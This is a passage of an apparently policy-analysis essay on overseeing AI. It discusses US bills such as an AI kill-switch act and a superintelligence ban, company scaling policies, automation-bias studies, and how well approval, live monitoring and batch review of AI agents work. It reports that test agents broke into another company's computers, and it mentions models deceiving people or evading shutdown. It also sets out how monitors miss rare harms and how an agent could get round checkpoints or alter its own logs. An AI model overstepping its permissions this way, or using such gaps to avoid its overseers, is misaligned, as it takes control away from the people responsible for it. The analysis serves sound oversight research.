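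OpenAI's lawyers might not win that argument. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company's computers have left that environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company could rely on that phrase. Congress could close the gap by making the bill cover any test in which a model affects computers outside the test, as well as models that companies use only internally. The version on Lieu's website dates from 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why the bill doesn't deal with it.

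This bill is a partial exception to the division between use and capability, because the cost of training would trigger a duty to keep a system stoppable, not just to test it or report on it. But the bill would not require anyone to watch the system, so a company could have a working shutdown switch and no one on duty who knew when to use it.

### A pause and a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader bill on 23 September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (reportedly S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would permanently ban developing or using superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI.

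*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Three weeks earlier, the sponsors had set a lower threshold in a one-page summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar. It included any system that matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill's scope would depend heavily on which tasks count and whether a system has to outperform an average person or an expert.

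The pause has a simpler trigger. According to Stan, it would start immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, but it requires European developers above it to test their models and report incidents, whereas the pause would require American developers to stop. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice the threshold to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore affect many companies besides the few trying to build superintelligence.

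The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who opposed it would have a reason to staff the department quickly and write permissive rules.

Once work resumed, companies would have to submit plans before they developed an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor systems throughout their development and use. It would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading shutdown commands. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies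 could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

Casar also drew attention to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to deceive people, change its own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that show these traits, but Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions only as a warning sign. This difference matters because existing chatbots can already deceive people in some circumstances, so a rule against precursors, read strictly, might ban models that millions of people use.

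The Sanders and Casar bill goes beyond testing, reporting and audits by using a system's capability and compute to determine whether it may exist. Of these rules, it comes closest to what the last-invention argument supports.

### Prospects after the November elections

Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the remaining weeks. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking leadership post, on 18 November, which should help the bill next year if it fails this year.

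Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. That control will end in January, but the bill will still face large obstacles.

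Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes even if every Democrat agreed. President Donald Trump, who has resisted broad federal regulation of AI, could veto a bill that passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and about 31 short in the House.

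These numbers favour bills that some Republicans already support. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes support in both parties for requiring developers of the most advanced models to follow a risk management framework, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The Kill Switch bill has a Republican sponsor and would require something most people would assume AI companies already have. A ban on superintelligence is much less likely to become law while Trump is president.

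Lau and colleagues think that state legislatures may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November. Lieu has used the prospect of state laws to press AI companies, asking whether they would prefer one set of federal rules or fifty sets from the states.

### Voluntary promises to the White House

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. In June 2026 the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he signed an accord with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

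According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits. Trump encouraged the companies to police themselves, though the accord leaves room for later regulation. It applies to the six signatories because they signed it, not because of what their models can do, so it would not cover a new company with an equally dangerous model.

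An audit can be useful without legal force, but a company that can choose its auditor, limit what the auditor sees and ignore the findings has little to fear from it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. Its US policy director, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do.

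### Capability thresholds inside companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests its models against these thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

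A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level. The company began a limited release two days later and restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests.

The threshold led to limits on who could use Astra and what it would do for them, but not to a rule that a person must watch each of its actions. A business that buys access to Astra for its accounts department decides how closely to supervise the model.

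Requiring safeguards during development is sensible because a model can do harm before its release, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. But OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. SB 53 gives such policies some legal force, because California can fine a large developer that breaks the framework it published under the law. However, the developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

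In 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outran its safeguards. It has since changed this central promise. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes the promise and similar ones by OpenAI and Meta, and says that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them.

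Anthropic had already dropped its pledge. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks both adequate safeguards and a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Sanders's complaint about OpenAI was somewhat unfair by the time he made it on 3 September, because the company had paused part of its training for two weeks in August.

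There is a case for Anthropic's change, since a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But a promise to pause only with a comfortable lead is least useful in a close race. No developer has such a lead then, so if they all adopted this condition, none would have to pause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed another check on developers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He called for embedded evaluators, meaning independent experts who work inside an AI company. He also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of progress and countries to cooperate on it. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

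Someone who reads only published reports sees what the company chooses to publish. An evaluator inside the company can ask to see the logs, compare them with what staff say, and find out whether the night shift could halt an agent. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting before Amodei's essay. This access let METR study unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

Embedded evaluators oversee the developer more than the AI system. They might find that nobody is monitoring a company's agents, but someone with authority over the company would have to act on the finding. Under the September commitments, the company itself holds that authority unless a law lets a regulator intervene.

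## How well do people supervise automated systems?

People usually do better work with a good automated system than without one, but they are much less good at noticing when it is wrong. A rule that puts a person in charge of an AI system relies mostly on that person's ability to notice errors. Researchers have tested this ability in doctors, drivers and people solving puzzles, often by making a machine fail on purpose and recording what the person did next.

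### Automation bias among doctors

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on legal liability for AI, cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors that clinicians made with AI help. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. They read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The researchers chose at random who began with the AI, so that practice would not favour either condition.

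The AI made the clinicians much more accurate. They were right 87.2 per cent of the time alone and 96.4 per cent with its help, while the AI was right on about 91 per cent of the scans. In 8,000 readings, they made 290 errors with the AI, compared with more than 1,000 without it. In 132 of those 290 errors, or 45.5 per cent, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong diagnosis from the AI.

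But a supervisor has to catch the machine's errors, and the clinicians got worse at that with the AI's advice. The study's breakdown of results implies that on the scans the AI misread, they were right about 77 per cent of the time alone and 67 per cent with its advice. The AI's low-confidence diagnoses still misled them, even though the researchers had warned them that these were unreliable and the screen showed the confidence level each time. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them.

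The effect was much larger in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong on 30 per cent of cases, so we should not expect drops of this size in practice.

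Experience helped in that study, and it helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), which tested false alarms about bulging blood vessels in the brain. Inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 per cent after it had marked a suspected aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable equally often with or without the AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, which is too few to establish that false alarms don't affect experts.

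### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis may be unsure what the scan shows, but it is harder to explain why a driver would let a car hit an object in plain view. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 Volvo employees, one at a time, in a car that steered itself almost perfectly behind another car on a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved and revealed an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. For the first 30 drivers, the test car braked by itself. The other 76 had to act, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

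The researchers had tried hard to prevent this. They gave 16 of the 76 drivers a manual that told them to supervise the car continuously, and warned them whenever they looked away for too long. Five of the 16 (31 per cent) crashed. The other 60 also had training about a week earlier, which explained that the car would not brake for certain obstacles, and half of them got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen of the 60 (27 per cent) crashed, and the difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance.

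The reminders did keep the drivers' eyes on the road. Without them, 11 of the first 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. With the manual and reminders, nobody looked away for that long. But the five who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while those who avoided the bag rated theirs at about 3.5. Most of the five said they had expected the car to deal with the bag. Some also pointed out that it was a controlled test and that hitting the bag would probably not be dangerous, so fewer people might crash on a real road.

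*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it among trainee radiologists. In a simulation, the AI gave them wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases that the trainees had classified correctly, they still followed the AI and changed their recommendation for the patient. A log showing that a supervisor opened the right screen, or even identified the fault, is therefore weak evidence that she would have stopped the system.

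### Do people and AI do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores vary). The combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

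The result depended on the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as in a diagnosis, the combination scored 0.27 below the better of the two. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it scored 0.19 above the better of the two, but this gain was not statistically significant.

Relative skill mattered more. People and AI together gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, an AI judging whether hotel reviews were fake was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people alone and 69 per cent for people who saw the AI's answer, so the combination did worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are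 better than the AI are also better at knowing when to overrule it.

If that is right, human approval will add least to accuracy where AI is strongest. The knee study is an exception, since the AI was more accurate than the average clinician and the two together still did better than either alone. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for some kinds of oversight. A reviewer who wrongly blocks 50 refunds and stops one large payment to a fraudster lowers the system's accuracy, but she may still save the retailer more than her mistakes cost.

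The experiments were also all published between January 2020 and June 2023, before companies began to use agents widely. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a June 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits when people worked with AI. This is consistent with the earlier result, because doctors can do better with AI than without it and still do worse than the AI alone. The healthcare studies usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

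Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies in the 2024 analysis and argued that most had given people no chance to learn. A typical participant worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants got that feedback. In those conditions, the human–AI combination scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 below in conditions without feedback, though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

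The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination scored 0.31 below the better performer. With explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive until people learn how often such explanations mislead. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the experiments might explain the result.

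### Cognitive surrender

Chatbots might make automation bias worse because they write fluently and sound confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this concern but found no study that tested it directly. However, experiments at the Wharton business school show that people readily adopt a chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

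In a study by Shaw and Nave, some participants worked alone and others could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on more than half of the questions. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgment as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one defined step and still directs the reasoning.

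Relying on the chatbot could still be sensible. If the two effects stay the same size whatever the chatbot's overall accuracy, people gain on average as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time:

25 × 0.375 = 15 × 0.625

Most current chatbots easily pass that mark on short puzzles. But a supervisor is needed for the questions the chatbot gets wrong, and on those the participants did worse than people who had no chatbot.

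Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Shaw and Nave think AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. That claim goes well beyond the evidence from experiments, which used short questions and gave participants little to lose. People who trusted AI less, enjoyed effortful thinking more or scored higher on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) deferred to the AI less often, so an employer could probably find better supervisors by selecting for these traits.

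### Why rare failures are hard to catch

Experimenters make machines fail often because they would otherwise wait too long for results. In real use, a good system seldom fails, so most actions that look wrong to a reviewer are harmless.

Suppose the retailer's agents take 100,000 actions and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. She flags 90 of the 100 harmful actions, but also 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The chance that any one of her alarms is real is

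90 / (90 + 4,995) = 0.018

or fewer than 2 in 100. If someone spends ten minutes investigating each alarm, the retailer pays for almost nine and a half hours of work for every harmful action it finds.

| Change to the review | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| She flags every harmful action | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
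| She flags only 0.5% of harmless actions | 90 | About 500 | 15% |
| She reviews only the riskiest 10,000 actions | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Making the reviewer better at spotting harm hardly raises the share of alarms that are real. Reducing false alarms raises it a great deal. So does sending her fewer and riskier actions, as long as they include all the harmful ones, which is one reason to use checkpoint approval.

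The reviewer's 90 per cent may not last, either. After 50 false alarms in a row she has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. If she starts dismissing half of her alarms without looking, the retailer stops 45 harmful actions instead of 90. This problem grows as systems improve. Victor and colleagues cite an analysis of 18 studies from fields including aviation and industrial control. More automation improved routine work but left people less aware of what was happening and less able to recover when something failed, an effect researchers call the irony of automation.

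### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was supervising it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that a person in a complex automated system may become a moral crumple zone, absorbing the blame for a failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* quotes her as saying that such a person "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system malfunctions.

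*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a 2023 simulator study, shows how unfair it could be to blame human supervisors for accidents. Thirty-two people supervised a car that steered itself until it reached a bend it couldn't handle. All of them left their lane and drifted into the path of oncoming traffic, so the fault lay mainly in the task. Because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel, they took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, and a car at 70 kilometres an hour travels 23 to 34 metres in that time. The study concluded that lawyers and courts should reconsider what they expect of drivers in this position.

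Responsibility is often more mixed. The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* recounts how a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its backup driver was watching television on her phone. She could have watched the road, but investigators of this and other crashes involving automated cars also pointed to drivers' overreliance on automation, and said that more attention should be paid to how foreseeable such misuse is. If a company can predict that some of its supervisors will stop watching, it shares responsibility for what happens when one of them does.

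### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm even if nobody is injured or blamed. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do most of what the policies require. The policies still help to legitimise flawed or controversial algorithms. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a faulty tool can say that an official makes the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can then blame the official for errors.

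Green wants the agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before it adopts the tool. The public should then be able to review that evidence. This order is sensible because an agency that has already bought a system has a strong interest in finding the oversight adequate.

His objection is strongest when oversight replaces other safeguards. It is weaker against the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy and risk management as well as human oversight (Article 14). But Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, points out that regulators can check a company's procedures but not how much control its supervisors really have. He notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines partly address this problem. Under them, adding a person to the process does not take a system out of the high-risk category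 if that person cannot in practice overturn its output.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The usual reply to these results is that the experiments tested badly designed supervision. An opinion article in Digi.no, a Norwegian technology site, attributes this view to Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the 2024 meta-analysis. He wants people to set limits and stopping rules for an AI system instead of approving each output. The meta-analysis supports this only slightly. Only three of its experiments divided a task between people and AI in advance. Those combinations scored 0.22 above the better of the two working alone, but the confidence interval runs from 0.42 below to 0.87 above.

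Another remedy is to have people reach their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Participants did this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study. Seeing the AI's answer afterwards raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). These losses are far smaller than those in the mammography experiment, but the tasks and the machines' errors were different, so a fair test would show similar readers the same cases, with the AI's answer either before or after their own judgment. Having people answer first also takes more time, which would remove much of the benefit of an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day.

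A company could also hide the AI's advice in the cases where it misleads people most. Wang and colleagues estimated that withholding 16 of their 200 AI diagnoses would have prevented 41.7 per cent of the misleading events and lost only 3.2 per cent of the helpful ones, but total errors would have fallen by only 8.6 per cent, from 290 to 265. This was a simulation, and the researchers picked the 16 diagnoses using results from the same experiment, so the strategy would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

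Shaw and Nave put some people under time pressure, and paid others for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Accuracy fell with time pressure and rose with payment and feedback. Under all these conditions, a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate than those working alone. Incentives and feedback may have weakened cognitive surrender but did not remove it. This is stronger evidence than the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues because Shaw and Nave controlled the conditions, but their participants had only a short time to learn.

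Training has a mixed record. Explicit warnings did little to help Volvo's drivers or the clinicians who read knee scans, but years of practice at the task itself seem to protect radiologists at least partly. Airlines teach pilots how automatic systems fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally, which The Straits Times describes as a lesson from past disasters. If a company lets AI do all the routine work, after a few years nobody on its staff may have enough practice to supervise it.

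Seeded errors are known mistakes that an organisation plants in a reviewer's work to see whether she catches them. Dratsch and colleagues did much the same when they used 12 wrong suggestions to measure how often radiologists went along with a mistake. Seeding errors is a good way to measure supervision, though that experiment doesn't show that it improves it. If the retailer planted 100 errors and its reviewer caught 90, her true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 84 and 96 per cent. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and the retailer has to make sure that a test deletion she misses never reaches the live database.

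## Which forms of oversight can work for AI agents?

A person who supervises an AI agent can approve its actions beforehand, watch it work, check the results later, limit what it can do, or shut it down. These methods take very different amounts of her time and fail in different ways.

Suppose the retailer expands its database agent's job to include correcting customer records, answering routine emails and issuing refunds. The agent takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day, or about four a minute, where an action is a single step such as opening a record or sending an email. The retailer can undo 98 per cent of these actions. The other 40 a day are permanent, such as a refund paid to a customer's card or a deletion with no backup. This 2 per cent share is higher than the 0.8 per cent in Anthropic's tool-call data, which came largely from software engineering.

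### Approval of every action

In one form of oversight, the software holds each action the agent proposes until a reviewer approves, changes or rejects it. The reviewer can stop any action that looks wrong, but she is less likely to catch harm that builds up over several steps. If the agent copies the customer list into a shared folder in the morning and opens that folder to outsiders in the afternoon, each step may look harmless by itself.

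Reviewing 2,000 actions at 30 seconds each takes nearly 17 hours. The retailer would need more than two full-time reviewers for one agent, and about 2,080 for 1,000 agents. Thirty seconds is also too short to review the decisions that matter most. No reviewer could find out in that time, for example, whether a tax program reads a table once a year.

People also stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also ran a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of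 the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of these requests. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Low stakes might explain why they caught so few commands, but not why they caught fewer as sessions went on. Some of that decline may occur because people who click quickly also get through more requests.

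The automated check blocked 89.0 per cent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both the check and a tester to approve each command would have raised the share blocked in this test to just 89.6 per cent.

Many users avoid approval requests anyway. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with them turned off. Experienced users let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as new ones. If a company requires approval of everything, its staff are likely to look for ways round the rule.

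Requiring human approval for every action is still practical for an agent that takes a dozen important actions a day, because a reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in two hours.

### Checkpoint approval

To use checkpoint approval, the retailer has to decide in advance which actions a person must approve. Singapore's framework for agents suggests requiring approval when an action is high-stakes, irreversible, or unusual for that agent, or when the user has asked to approve it.

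If only the retailer's 40 permanent actions need approval, and the reviewer spends three minutes on each, reviewing one agent takes two hours a day. A thousand agents would need 250 reviewers instead of 2,080, even though each decision gets six times as much time. Reviewers can use the extra time to look up what a table contains or why a customer wants a refund.

Oversight then depends on correctly sorting reversible actions from irreversible ones. Many actions are reversible only until another person or program relies on them, so the sorting has to take account of that deadline. If an agent enters a wrong address for a customer, the retailer can restore the old one, but once the warehouse has shipped a parcel there, correcting the record doesn't bring the parcel back.

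Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example of such sorting. The agent can freely read and search files, and it can edit files within its project because programmers can restore earlier versions. Most riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to the automated check. A person takes over if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent writes a short program and runs it, the check evaluates what the program would do. Any checkpoint needs a rule like this, because an agent could otherwise carry out a protected action through an unprotected one, even by accident.

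A reviewer also has to know exactly what she is approving. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent tried to delete versions on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on his own computer. Similarly, a manager who approves a request to "tidy up old records" has not agreed to let the agent delete the tax table. The request should name the table, the number of records in it and the date of the last backup.

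People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual permissions. Users see a plan before the work starts, when it is still easy to change direction. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't show that they are catching dangerous plans.

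### When requests outnumber reviewers

Software companies have for years required a colleague to review a developer's proposed changes, bundled into a pull request, before they join the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this checkpoint at a software company with 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had twice as much to review.

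The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Because the number of pull requests tripled, these figures imply that about nine times as many went without human review. Automated review made up for much of the decline in human review, rising from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests.

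The company saw no sudden drop in quality, and developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before. But He and colleagues note that reversals don't reveal hidden defects or code that will be hard to maintain. They also could not assign the AI tools at random, and in their main estimate AI accounts for a smaller increase, of about 1.5 times. That uncertainty matters more for claims about productivity than for oversight, since people had to review the extra work whatever caused it.

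Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code even got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

Each review may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to approval and merging.

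Suppose the retailer's reviewer has two hours to check 60 requests from the agent. She can spend two minutes on each, or spend the full three minutes on 40 and make the agent wait until the next day for the rest. A company that measures only output will push her towards the first choice, and its figures won't show that she is checking less carefully. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review, and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output.

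### Live monitoring with power to interrupt

In live monitoring, the supervisor is "on the loop", meaning she watches a display of the agent's actions and can pause or redirect it. She can notice patterns that no single approval request would reveal, such as the agent issuing the same refund repeatedly.

How much harm she prevents depends on how fast the agent works and how long she takes to stop it:

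harm before the stop = harmful actions per minute × minutes until the stop × cost of each action

Suppose the agent gets stuck and issues mistaken $50 refunds at its usual four actions a minute. The supervisor takes 15 minutes to notice, then five more to confirm the mistake and suspend the agent's login. By then the agent has paid out 80 refunds, worth $4,000. An agent ten times as fast would have paid out $40,000 in the same 20 minutes. To keep the loss at $4,000, the supervisor would have to notice the mistake, confirm it and suspend the login within two minutes.

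People can't keep up with this for long. An agent that takes ten actions a second completes 100 in the ten seconds someone might need to read an alert. Slowing the agent down is often easier. If the retailer limits it to one refund every five minutes, the same 20-minute delay costs about $200. The retailer could also have the software pause the agent and call the supervisor after ten refunds in an hour.

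Monitoring takes a person's full attention, which she can divide among only a few agents. If she checks eight agents in turn for a minute each, each one works unobserved for seven minutes between checks and takes about 28 actions in that time. With 16 agents, each takes about 60 unobserved actions between checks. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that constant alerts can also overload operators of critical infrastructure and delay their responses. A company can at least make an agent wait when nobody is watching. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

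Experienced users of Claude Code seem to monitor it, since they interrupt it more often than new users do. But most interruptions are ordinary steering. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000, users gave missing information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and in 17 per cent they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented it.

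Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered the user a choice of approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval or confirmation. These questions help a supervisor who is not watching closely, but they can't replace one, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may not detect the mistake and so may not ask. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

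### Review of batches afterwards

Under batch review, the agent works all day while software records its actions. The next morning, a reviewer reads a sample of the records, along with anything unusual. She reverses mistakes and changes the agent's instructions or permissions to prevent repeats.

Reviewing a sample of an agent's actions can reveal faults that are invisible in a single action. One refused refund may look reasonable, but a reviewer who sees a hundred might find that the agent refuses customers who write in poor English. The review is also fairly quick. At 30 seconds each, checking 200 of a day's 2,000 actions takes an hour and 40 minutes.

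A sample is good for finding repeated mistakes and poor for finding rare ones. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times a day, the chance that at least one instance falls in a 10 per cent random sample is about

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88

or 88 per cent. If it makes the mistake once a day, the chance is 10 per cent, so the mistake would take ten working days on average to appear. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises the mistake when she sees it.

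The agent keeps making mistakes until someone reviews its work. If it wrongly merges 20 pairs of customer records a day, a daily review leaves 20 pairs to separate and a weekly review leaves 100. Older merges will be harder to undo because staff may have added new orders to the records. For the 40 permanent actions, a review the next morning can only help prevent repeats.

Batch review also depends on a complete and accurate record. The Singapore Consensus recommends logs that show whether anyone has altered them later. If the retailer's agent has permission to clean up the folder that holds its own log, the reviewer can't rely on that log.

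### Limits set in advance

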